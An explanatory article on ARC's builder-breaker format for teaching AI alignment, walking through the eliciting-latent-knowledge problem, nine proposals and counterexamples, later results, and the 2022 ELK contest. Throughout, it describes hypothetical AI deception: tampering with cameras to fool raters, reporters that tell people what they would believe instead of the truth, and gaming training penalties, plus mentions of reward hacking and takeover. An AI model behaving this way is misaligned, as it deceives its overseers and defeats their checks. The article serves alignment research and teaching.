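# Builder-breaker exercises for teaching conceptual AI alignment problems

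## What the builder-breaker format is and what it is meant to teach

A builder-breaker exercise is a discussion game about the safety of AI systems. One player proposes a way to make an AI system safe, and the other looks for a situation in which the proposal would fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI safety, described its own research as a game of this kind in a December 2021 publication. Others have since used the game in workshops and courses.

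In one round, the builder might propose training an AI system to predict what a set of cameras would show after each plan it could carry out. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. The breaker then describes a case where the system understands the world better than the raters do, and one available plan hacks the cameras and feeds them fake footage. Fake footage can look better than any real outcome, so the raters give it top marks and the system carries out that plan. The builder can argue that this could never happen or offer a repair, such as AI assistants that tell the raters what a plan would do off camera. The breaker then looks for a new case. The proposal, the case and the repair all come from *My research methodology* (2021), a blog post by Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC.

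The builder proposes a way of training or using an AI system and argues that it is safe. The breaker responds with a counterexample, which is a specific situation, consistent with the stated assumptions, in which the proposal gives a bad result. "The camera software has a flaw that the raters have never heard of, and the top-rated plan exploits it" is a counterexample, but "The AI might deceive us" is too vague to be one. Each proposal or counterexample is one move, and a proposal and its counterexample make a round. Under ARC's rule, one counterexample defeats a proposal even if the situation is very unlikely, though not everyone accepts this standard.

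### Why the subject is hard to practise

Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Much alignment work consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, change something, and measure the difference. People work on conceptual alignment problems mainly by argument, because nobody can yet run an experiment that would settle them. One example is how to get honest answers from a system that understands far more than its makers.

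Young scientists usually acquire judgement by being wrong. The reaction fails, the network does not learn, the supervisor finds the gap in the proof, and after a few years the student can tell which ideas deserve a month of work. Students of conceptual alignment get little of this feedback. The systems they study do not exist, so they cannot run experiments on them to expose bad ideas, and they can spend years writing down insights that seem important without finding out whether any of them are. Tests on existing systems are of limited help, because successful deception and honesty look alike to the tester. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report in which ARC set out the builder-breaker game, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also worry that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon after AI passes that level, and that clear warnings may come only when the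 danger is already close.

In this format, the breaker's objections take the place of experiments. Christiano works this way mainly for speed, since it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how the algorithm behaves in practice. A learner can see a weak proposal fail within minutes and understand why. But the breaker's judgment is limited by what they know. A breaker who knows little about neural networks will let bad proposals through, and two players who share a mistaken belief can play for hours without noticing it.

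More feedback is available in 2026 than in 2021, but some is still missing. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back as ARC's executive director, writes that the last few years of evidence have strengthened the fear that penalising bad behaviour in training produces models that still pursue reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty. He sees no conceptual gap between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn reward and a more capable model that would try to take over a government. He still thinks people need to reason about imaginary cases in advance, as well as study incidents. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he would not bet on the way they fail showing anyone how to replace them. The case for teaching the builder-breaker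 format depends on some belief of this sort, because someone who expects experiments to give enough warning has much less reason to spend class time on it.

### The vault, the diamond and the camera

ARC demonstrated the game on a problem it named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows, including where humans cannot check. Christiano and his co-authors explain the problem with a story about a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The owner can watch the room through a camera.

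The central part of the system is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People judge the forecast footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for a sequence of actions whose forecast that model rates highly. Nobody has to understand the actions themselves, which makes the design both useful and dangerous. A sequence might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal while the diamond is taken away, and its forecast would look as good as that of a sequence that kept the diamond safe.

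But the predictor probably couldn't forecast the footage correctly in such a case unless its computation somewhere accounted for the swap. This is roughly the sense in which it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The knowledge is latent because it affects the forecast without appearing in it.

Christiano and colleagues do not object to the obvious remedy of adding more cameras, but they do not want to rely on it. A system that plans well enough might get around any number of sensors, and they dislike a future in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather ask the AI questions, so they add a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about what the predictor knows, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, the owner could reject every plan that involved tampering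 without learning how the tampering worked.

The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for events they understand. The builder therefore starts by proposing to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious to anybody. People label these cases, and the builder hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in hard ones.

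To reply, the breaker has to describe how the predictor and the human each reason, and the report models both as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate how probable each value of the others is. The human's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

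Two quite different reporters could come out of the training. The direct translator, which is the reporter that the builder wants, answers according to what the predictor knows. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, looks up which of the human's categories that position belongs to, and answers accordingly. The human simulator, which the builder does not want, answers as a human looking at the same observations would. It takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, they respond like this:

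| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that no viewer could detect | No | No | Yes |

Only cases like those in the upper two rows can go into the training data with reliable labels, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. Neither makes any errors there, so the data does not favor either one under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters differ only in cases like the bottom row, which are the cases a reporter is needed for.

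The example treats the predictor as a tidy Bayes net, which may seem rigged to a newcomer. Christiano and colleagues accept that real predictors will be messier, but argue that it would be strange to trust a method that works only on messy systems and fails on tidy ones. They add that simple cases make it possible to see exactly what went wrong. The simplification also helps with teaching, because a student can draw both reporters on a whiteboard.

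### Where the format came from

Christiano played both roles himself before ARC named them. *My research methodology* describes his work as alternating between proposing a plausible alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story of how it fails. He was concerned with what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted an algorithm for which no one could tell a plausible story of this failure, and he put the chance of finding one at 25–50%.

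Breakers have to defend their moves too, as one example in the post shows. Christiano tried to break a proposal called imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that still predicts the data. In his failure story, the AI system simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulation, without forming anything that corresponds to a human concept. This story doesn't work, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then weakened the story to a system whose model is merely cruder or more alien than ours, and the difficulty returned. A student who stopped after finding the flaw in the first story would have accepted a proposal that still had a problem.

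He finds a precedent in the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of secrecy. He concedes that the comparison is limited, because a theorist can write down a troublesome graph completely but can't do the same for a state of the world.

ARC's report turned this private habit into a game with two named players and a fixed sequence of moves. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center invited questions "no matter how basic or confused" and said it hoped people would understand the work well enough to start doing it themselves. A contest with cash prizes followed in 2022.

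There is not much in the bare procedure that is new. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has remarked that it is largely the ordinary philosophical method, and anyone who has taken a philosophy course will recognise it: someone defines knowledge as justified true belief, someone else describes a person who holds a justified true belief by luck, and the definition has to change. ARC's version differs mainly in what the builder may offer, which must be a way of training a system and not just a definition. (The Maker-Breaker games of combinatorics, in which two players take turns claiming points on a board, are a different thing with a similar name.)

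### Where the problem stands now

In its 2021 report, ARC hoped that within a year it would be well on the way to solving the problem, or would at least understand what made it so difficult. Nearly five years later, nobody appears to claim a solution that works in the worst case. The reference entry *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists the problem as open. Researchers still use the report's vocabulary. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under many strengths of oversight so that they generalise to stronger ones, starts from the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator.

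The most definite recent result is negative. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem in terms of causal diagrams. In their example, an AI system answers questions about weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers would also like to ask whether the sun was shining, but nobody measured that, so no reward can depend on it directly. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on how the system behaves is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Much as in the vault example, a system that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as right can do as well on the training objective as any other system, so performance alone can't identify the honest one.

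The theorem has two limits that matter to anyone using it against a builder. It rules out only training that is "certain to" produce an honest system, so such training could still often produce one by luck. It also covers only training that "depends only on how the system behaves", which leaves out methods that look inside the network or constrain how it computes. Christiano and colleagues had already moved in that direction. After every scheme for richer training data had met a counterexample, they turned to ways of favouring the direct translator among reporters that behave identically in training. The agreement between a line of informal rounds and a later proof is mildly encouraging for the format. It would be more encouraging if the proof were independent, but Friedl and colleagues designed their definitions to capture the 2021 discussion.

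The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved some distance from the original question. In posts after the report, it looked for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output, hoping to tell when an output looked good for an unusual reason. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a reorientation by 2025 towards the more specific aim of predicting a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. This could be useful for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million trials in all.

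Work in 2026 continues along this line. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights without running the network. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. ARC has also launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve on such estimates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that mechanistic anomaly detection, the hope of spotting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, is mostly set aside for now, and that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. A footnote in the post recalls the vault example, describing the value of anomaly detection as distinguishing a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody hacked the cameras. Christiano puts ARC's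 chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10%.

ELK has no answer key, so a student's proposal may be broken or not yet broken, but an instructor cannot mark it correct. The instructor does have one firm result, the 2026 theorem, to use against proposals that offer only better feedback on behaviour. Students who think ELK is ARC's current project need to be told that the current project grew out of it.

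### The skills it is supposed to train

People who recommend the exercise want it to teach four abilities. One is stating assumptions. When Christiano finds that a failure story contradicts something he believes about the world, he may write the belief down as an assumption and discard the stories that violate it. Learners tend to discover assumptions they had already made without noticing. For example, a student proposes that people should simply check the system's answers, the breaker asks who does the checking, and they find that the plan needs checkers who understand everything the system does.

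The breaker finds failures largely by being specific. Christiano refines a vague failure story by adding details, such as which configuration file the system changes, which email enlists outside help, and how a corrupted benchmark raises the reward. Some stories turn out to be implausible once the details are added, and he counts that as useful too. A story that defeats a whole class of algorithms is stronger, because the builder can get around a narrower one by changing a single detail.

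A builder has to work out what weakness a counterexample reveals and design the next proposal to address it, as AI assistants for the raters were meant to address hidden consequences. It is tempting to forbid only the exact case the breaker described. But a student who responds to the hacked camera by banning camera hacking has learned little, because the raters are still just as unaware of everything else that is hidden from them.

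The last ability is judging which ideas are promising, which scientists in other fields learn from years of failed experiments. The hope is that students will learn it through repetition, as they see the same difficulties recur in different proposals and come to recognise them early. This is the most valuable of the four abilities, but the game gives the least feedback on it. A student can learn in ten minutes that a counterexample works, while it can take years to find out whether she was right to pursue an idea. ARC's researchers still don't know whether they were right to pursue mechanistic anomaly detection.

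## Playing the game: proposals and counterexamples in the ELK report

In the Alignment Research Center's ELK report, Christiano and colleagues play nine rounds on the vault problem, writing both the builder's and the breaker's parts. Four of the builder's proposals try to give the reporter better training data. The other five penalise the reporter for features they expect a dishonest reporter to have. The breaker defeats all nine, though much less clearly in the late rounds than in the early ones.

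### What counts as a legal move

The builder has to propose a training strategy that specifies what data the reporter trains on and what the training rewards or penalises. For example, the builder might propose training the reporter on videos in which people are sure what happened. "Make the AI honest" doesn't qualify, because the breaker can't test it. A strategy can leave out details at first. The breaker tries to defeat every version of the idea at once, and if that proves too hard, the builder fills in details until the breaker has something specific to attack. The strategy may use only a little more computation than training the same AI without safety measures, because otherwise developers would still have an economic reason to build the dangerous version.

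The breaker has to specify a world by describing how the predictor works out what will happen and how people answer questions about it. The description should leave out details that make no difference, such as who is president. The world must be internally consistent and meet every stated assumption. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the builder's training could produce in that world.

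In a counterexample, the bad reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the AI must understand the question and know that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI understands a question if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case. They think it most likely knows that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened. A breaker can use a case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one. A case in which a thief replaces the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one by one over many years, doesn't work, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond was still there. A world in which people blame the flu on miasma (bad air) and the AI knows about viruses doesn't work either, because the human idea of miasma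 is too confused for "Was there miasma at the party?" to have a definite answer.

After the breaker names a world, the builder describes the reporter that training should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can then challenge the scenario by asking for more details, pointing out a contradiction, or arguing that training would produce the honest reporter after all. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker has to find another world. If it fails, the builder needs another strategy, although ARC's researchers often let the builder first revise the desired reporter and borrow ideas from the bad one. They rarely spell out every detail of a move, but a player must be able to do so when asked, much as a mathematician may leave a proof informal if she is confident she could formalise it.

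A reporter could answer correctly until 2022 and say "banana" from then on, and no training data from before 2022 would count against it. The ELK report does not use this as a counterexample because ordinary regularisation, which discourages a network from learning needless complications, would probably get rid of such a reporter. The objection would also teach the builder nothing, since a breaker could raise it against any proposal.

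*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's rules for a contest held in early 2022, suggests looking for cases where you "get what you train for", and breakers can use this advice to find better objections. Training works by making a number called the loss as small as possible. The breaker imagines a model that chooses every answer to make the loss small, then looks for a situation in which this gives a bad result. The builder can respond by explaining why the training wouldn't produce such a model, perhaps because a penalty counts against it, or by showing that the approach is safe even if the model is deliberately working to lower its loss. A breaker who is stuck can write the loss out in full and ask what the easiest way to lower it would be. Most of the bad reporters below are answers to that question.

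### Better training data

The human simulator was the counterexample to the baseline proposal, which trains the reporter on easy cases. The proposal looked promising because the predictor must represent some of what is happening in the vault, and translating that into words seems the most natural way to answer questions. But the labels recorded only what a person concluded from the footage and the actions, and choosing easy cases just made those conclusions more accurate.

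So the builder looks for a labeller who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan on 9. A viewer looking for tampering thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them, and decides that all is well. A reporter that imitates the viewer now makes a mistake in training that the direct translator doesn't.

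The breaker replies by improving the bad reporter so that it imitates an ideal viewer, who checks all hundred flaws and therefore finds number 9. This reporter goes wrong only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator goes wrong in those cases too, so the training data again gives no reason to favour either. The two reporters differ once the vault's AI can plan better than any human operator. It might corrupt the camera's memory through some quirk of transistors that no person knows about, and a human viewer wouldn't find this however carefully they checked. The operator's tricks don't cover such cases because, although she knew where to look, she didn't know anything that a viewer couldn't have understood.

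The next proposal is to use AI assistants to extend what people know. The assistants design experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain the results until the operator understands far more about transistors than anybody does today. She then runs the vault and labels the videos using this new knowledge. A reporter that imitates people as they are now gets those labels wrong. The assistants might themselves be dishonest. Researchers have suggested ways to prevent this, mostly by breaking each task into pieces small enough for people to check, and the breaker grants that these methods work perfectly. After spending some time looking for flaws in them, Christiano had come to think that the worst difficulties remain even when they work.

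The breaker instead objects to the cost. The predictor learned through gradient descent, whereas research produces knowledge that people can follow, and the two methods may not reach the same knowledge at the same cost. For example, training a stronger version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less than training a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In the breaker's world, assistants that could teach people everything the vault's AI knows would cost far more to train than the vault's AI did. The builder can't afford them, so training could produce a reporter that imitates the best-informed person the budget allows.

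The rules allow the builder to reply by showing that groups of people doing research could learn anything gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues say this would undermine the counterexample, but they don't see how the builder would argue it, or how the builder would catch out a breaker who simply said "no" whenever asked whether people could discover a particular fact.

If gradient descent is so much more efficient than research, perhaps people can use it themselves. This method is called imitative generalization, and Christiano tried to break it in *My research methodology*. It searches over possible changes to people's model of the world. For each change, a trained model estimates what people would predict if they adopted it, and the search keeps the change that gives the best predictions. People then adopt the improved model of the world and use it to label the videos. The builder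 hopes to get the best model of the world that any method could find with the available resources, whereas research had produced only the best one that people could find by themselves.

The builder assumes the new model will add facts about transistors and keep the familiar objects. The breaker describes a world where the model that predicts best has no "diamond" or "robber" in it. People who adopt that model can predict every pixel of the footage but cannot say whether the diamond is in the room.

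This doesn't quite rule out the idea. Suppose aliens who are simulating our universe gave people the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns its output into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code themselves, but once they had it, they might locate themselves in it within a few years, and the right match between its variables and ordinary objects might be obvious once somebody thought of it. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a procedure that would let people recognise the right match in any model a breaker might propose, and they don't have one. They call the problem ontology identification, which means working out which parts of the AI's model correspond to the things people care about. It is much the same problem as training the reporter, so they describe themselves as "back to square one".

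### Penalties on the reporter

After these four defeats, the builder stops looking for better labels and starts to look at how a reporter computes its answers. Each of the remaining proposals adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = error + weight × penalty

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have zero error, and the training favours whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs to find a penalty that is larger for the simulator than for the other reporter in every world the breaker can describe.

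The builder proposes penalising the reporter's complexity, measured, for example, by the sum of the squares of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The penalty is meant to favour the direct translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's model. That sounds simpler than the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people think, including how each concept bears on the others. The builder can even train a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator for that question would need only a few definitions, while a simulator would still need the entire human model.

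The breaker makes the predictor larger. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human model, but the translator's definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. To answer how many people are in a room, for example, the translator has to pick out a person. This is fairly easy if it works from rigid bodies, harder from molecules, and harder still from atoms or fields. At some point the definitions take up more space than the whole human model. The ELK report admits that this example isn't very realistic, and the definitions can't keep growing forever because the physical world has finite complexity.

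The ELK report also works the argument through in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. The predictor keeps track of every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and they have learned to recognise a few kinds of object by how the counts change, such as one that contains five cells and moves diagonally. A simulator has to store how these objects behave, and a translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one. If the objects are very large, the space needed to store the patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the space needed for the rules of behaviour grows more slowly. This is a good example for students who suspect the vault story is too vague, because they can check each step on paper.

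**Computation time.** To answer a question, the simulator has to reason through the footage as a person would, while the translator may only have to look up something the predictor has already worked out. The builder therefore penalises computation. The breaker again responds by enlarging the predictor. If its model has ten trillion nodes, the translator may have to examine a great many of them to answer almost any question. The builder points out that the translator still reuses the predictor's reasoning while the simulator starts from scratch, and that this saving may grow as AI systems get larger. The breaker then questions whether the simulator's reasoning is hard, since the questions people put in the training data may be easy. Problems that nobody can solve quickly, such as decoding an encrypted message without the key, don't favour either reporter because neither can solve them.

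As a made-up example, suppose that loss = error + 0.01 × computation and that both reporters make no errors in training.

| | Human simulator | Direct translator | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: small predictor, hard questions | 100 units, loss 1.0 | 10 units, loss 0.1 | the translator |
| World B: huge predictor, easy questions | 10 units, loss 0.1 | 100 units, loss 1.0 | the simulator |

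The builder was thinking of world A. The breaker needs only to show that world B is possible.

Changing the weight of 0.01, often a student's first idea, can't help in world B. Both errors are zero there, so a different weight multiplies both losses by the same amount and the simulator still has the lower one. The weight does matter if the labels contain mistakes. Suppose some wrong labels in world A give the translator an error of 0.5, which the simulator avoids by copying the mistakes. The translator's loss is now 0.6, still below the simulator's 1.0, and it would stay lower unless the error reached 0.9. A larger weight would leave room for more mistakes, but too large a weight will make training pick a reporter that answers "yes" to everything and computes nothing.

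The builder can do better in world B by changing the questions. If the simulator uses 150 units on some training questions and the translator uses 100, the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, so the translator again has the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone will find a data set of this kind. They say this counterexample leaves the builder much more hope than any earlier one.

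**Downstream variables.** The predictor first computes what happens in the vault and then what the camera will show, so the forecast footage comes last, or most "downstream". A reporter that needs the finished footage before it can answer looks suspicious. The builder penalizes each reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that produced the values it reads. If its own computation weren't penalized, a reporter could get around this by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the entire forecast itself.

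Suppose the predictor goes through a robbery in 100 steps. At step 20 the robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera. At step 40 he takes the diamond, and at step 90 the screen rips and the viewers see that something is wrong. The translator can answer after step 40 that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to wait until the end, because what a viewer would say depends on whether the screen rips.

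The breaker now describes a reporter that searches for an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is, and answers "yes" as soon as it finds either one. In training, where people's beliefs are correct, this shortcut gives the right answers and saves computation time. The breaker then introduces a more careful robber. At step 20 he rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond at step 40 only if nobody can ever find out. At step 20 the predictor can't yet determine whether he will steal it, but it can already rule out any viewer thinking the diamond is missing. The shortcut reporter therefore stops at step 20 and answers that the diamond is safe.

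The builder proposes penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th, which would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

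The breaker's new reporter still imitates people, but it also stores a description of the predictor it trained with. Before each answer, it checks one random detail of the predictor against the description and gives a nonsensical answer if they don't match. It works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on the penalty. The description is short if the predictor is simple, as in a world with an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. But a good predictor also needs information about how the world starts out, including all its information about human psychology, and that takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues still expect the proposal to fail, but they don't consider the question settled.

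The last proposal checks whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. Suppose that some plans for the vault repeatedly access the same place in memory, which looks harmless to people but helps corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while people would put it at 1%. Both put the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1%. The predictor therefore forecasts footage of a safe diamond in about half of these cases.

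The simulator interprets this footage as a person would, judging it equally likely that somebody tampered with the camera or that the vault stopped the robber. Over all the cases, it reports tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and almost never both. If the two events were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as one would expect of unrelated events. The builder can penalise a reporter for reporting the two events together much less often than if they were unrelated.

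The breaker's reporter starts from the simulator's answers and adds false correlations to cancel the suspicious ones. To do this, it has to know in which direction people's expectations are wrong, and running the enormous predictor repeatedly to find out would take too much compute. But a model only twice the size of the human model might be enough to find people's errors, and running it would take little compute compared with translating from a predictor a trillion times the size of the human model. The ELK report calls this argument "very far from watertight" and says there may well be some consistency check that gives honesty a large advantage.

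### The features of a hard test case

For its contest, ARC listed the awkward features of these worlds, along with a few others. A new proposal had to work in a world with all of them, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other.

- The predictor's concepts can differ from ours so much that translating between them takes a very long description.
- The human model is simpler than the predictor's model, by as large a margin as the breaker likes.
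- The predictor's model can be as large as the breaker likes, and each human concept depends on a sizeable share of it, so that translation can take any amount of computation.
- Reasoning well enough as a person would is computationally easy, at least on the questions that people can think of. The builder may still look for a trick that generates hard ones.
- A model that is trying to answer a question can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
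- Despite its size, the predictor's model has a short description, simpler than the human model.
- Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees and that looks entirely normal to people.
- After the tampering, there may be nothing anyone can do that would reveal it, for example because a convincing simulation has taken the place of the camera's view.
- Plans with undetectable tampering need not resemble plans with detectable tampering, and their early steps can't be used for the detectable kind.

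The last two features block ideas that students often think of early, such as inspecting the vault again later, or training the AI to recognise clumsy tampering and hoping that it will also recognise skilful tampering. A student can also use the list to test a proposal before anyone attacks it. ARC advised builders who suggest a penalty to work through at least one concrete case with all nine features and confirm that the penalty favours the direct translator there. This is hard because builders are tempted to change their assumptions to suit each test, imagining a small predictor when testing a complexity penalty and a simple human model when testing something else. The list prevents this by giving them a fixed set of features to include.

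### What the order of the rounds shows

The conclusions alone show that nine ideas fail. The sequence of proposals and counterexamples also shows what each idea assumed and how the builder used its failure.

| Proposal | What the builder had assumed | What the builder tries next |
|---|---|---|
| Train on cases people can label | Honesty on easy cases carries over to hard ones | Labels from someone who knows what she did |
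| Let an operator label her own tricks | Viewers could not have worked the tricks out | Assistants that give people new knowledge |
| Use AI help to improve human understanding | People can learn what the predictor knows at a similar cost | Gradient descent to find a better model for people to adopt |
| Have people adopt the best model | The best model still contains diamonds and robbers | A penalty on the reporter's complexity |
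| Penalise complexity | Translating takes less space than simulating a person | A penalty on time, since a translator can reuse the predictor's work |
| Penalise computation time | Simulating a person is hard on the training questions | A charge for reading the predictor's late results |
| Penalise reliance on downstream variables | The truth becomes clear before people's beliefs do | A penalty for working with many predictors |
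| Penalise working with many predictors | A simulator can't cheaply depend on the predictor's details | Checks that compare answers across cases |
| Penalise inconsistency across cases | Faking consistency costs more than being honest | None, but a better check may exist |

The breaker needed surprisingly few new ideas. In the data rounds, the bad reporter always imitates a person, and the breaker only changes which person, from an ordinary viewer to a perfectly careful one and then to the best-informed one available. After three rounds, a learner can guess how the breaker will answer the next proposal for better labels, which is probably the best reason to play the rounds in order. The answers to the penalties are harder to guess, because most of them require the breaker to find a new way for imitation to score well under the penalty.

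The builder's decision to give up on labels also makes more sense to a student who works through the proposals in order. By then, the breaker had granted that the assistants were honest and that the search for a better model worked, yet the reporter could still be a simulator. A student who skips straight to penalties has little reason to expect labels to fail, and she may go back to them as soon as the breaker finds a problem with her first penalty.

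Real research is messier than these nine rounds. Christiano and colleagues chose simple proposals to demonstrate their method and put the approaches they found most promising in an appendix. These approaches had no clear counterexample, partly because they were not yet definite enough to break. They were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers would be consistent because the predictor's own model is consistent, while a simulator's would be consistent because it searches for a coherent story. They had no good account of what a "reason" is in this sense, or of how they would use one.

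## Judging learners' proposals: the ELK contest of 2022

In January and February 2022, ARC ran an open contest with cash prizes for ELK proposals and received 197. This is the largest recorded use of the builder-breaker format by people outside ARC. The entrants played the builder, while ARC's staff played the breaker and decided how much, if anything, to award each failed proposal.

### What ARC asked for

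To win, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published. The strategy could still be wrong, but it qualified for $5,000 if the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. ARC promised $50,000 for a strategy that its researchers had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for good ideas its researchers already knew, and for entrants who found a new counterexample or clarified some part of the problem. This made the contest feasible for beginners, who only had to make one good contribution.

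If several entrants sent similar ideas, ARC reserved the right to post the idea in the comments with a counterexample. Later entries then had to handle that counterexample too. ARC had already given between $1,000 and $5,000 each to four people who posted ideas before the contest began, and had added counterexamples to their ideas to the list.

Teachers could copy how ARC dealt with vague proposals. Entrants could submit a broad idea if they also supplied a counterexample that defeated every version of it. Otherwise, the proposal had to be specific enough for ARC to see how to carry it out. ARC also warned that it would hold clever ways of penalising a model's behaviour to a higher standard, because it suspected that nobody could solve ELK without looking inside the model.

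ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it did not want to reward only ideas that were new to it. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people for ARC to hire. At the time, ARC's whole staff was Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC paid for finished proposals, which suits a recruiter, who mainly wants to know who is good, more than a teacher, who would want to know how far each entrant had come.

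### Questions and replies

ARC told people to ask clarifying questions "no matter how 'dumb'" and promised to try to answer all of them. Karnofsky expected most players to spend more than half their time working out the rules, and he thought he learned the most from the naive questions. After reading a draft of the ELK report, he had asked why some very basic steps would not solve the problem. ARC had assumed readers would see that if a person watching the footage would be fooled, so would a person who had the best possible AI help and looked at both the footage and the AI's actions. ARC rewrote the passage.

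The more than a hundred comments under ARC's contest post are a good guide to where newcomers get stuck. One person asked why ARC couldn't train the AI in a simulation and check directly whether the diamond was there. Another had discussed the vault with a group that mistook the robber for the enemy, when the worry is that the AI's own choice of plan will fool people. Somebody suggested fitting the diamond with a chip that sends signed, timestamped messages. Another reader wanted to see one strategy that ARC believed did solve ELK and that failed only because it required too many resources. An instructor should have an answer ready for that request, since students who see only broken proposals can't tell what a working one would look like.

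Some commenters played the breaker for each other. One posted a rough plan to reward the AI for thinking in concepts that people can understand. Another, who admitted to not being fully sure of the point, replied that the report's argument about gradient descent and science already covered this. The best predictor might be incomprehensible, so a developer who skipped the requirement would end up with the better product. The second commenter had only read about this counterexample but used it correctly.

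Entrants could also email an outline before writing a full proposal. ARC listed five replies they might get:

- the idea qualifies;
- it might qualify, but it needs to be clearer and to deal with a named issue;
- ARC can't easily understand it;
- it is unlikely to be on track;
- it definitely doesn't qualify.

An entrant can learn from these replies whether to go on, but only the second gives her anything to work on. None of them contains a counterexample, which is what a builder learns from in an ordinary round. ARC warned that it might run out of time to reply if it received more entries than it expected. Half an hour on each of 197 proposals comes to nearly a hundred hours, and ARC had two researchers.

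### The results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the proposals that had arrived before 14 January. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had submitted 30 proposals, which earned $70,000 in total. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on ARC's board made him ineligible.

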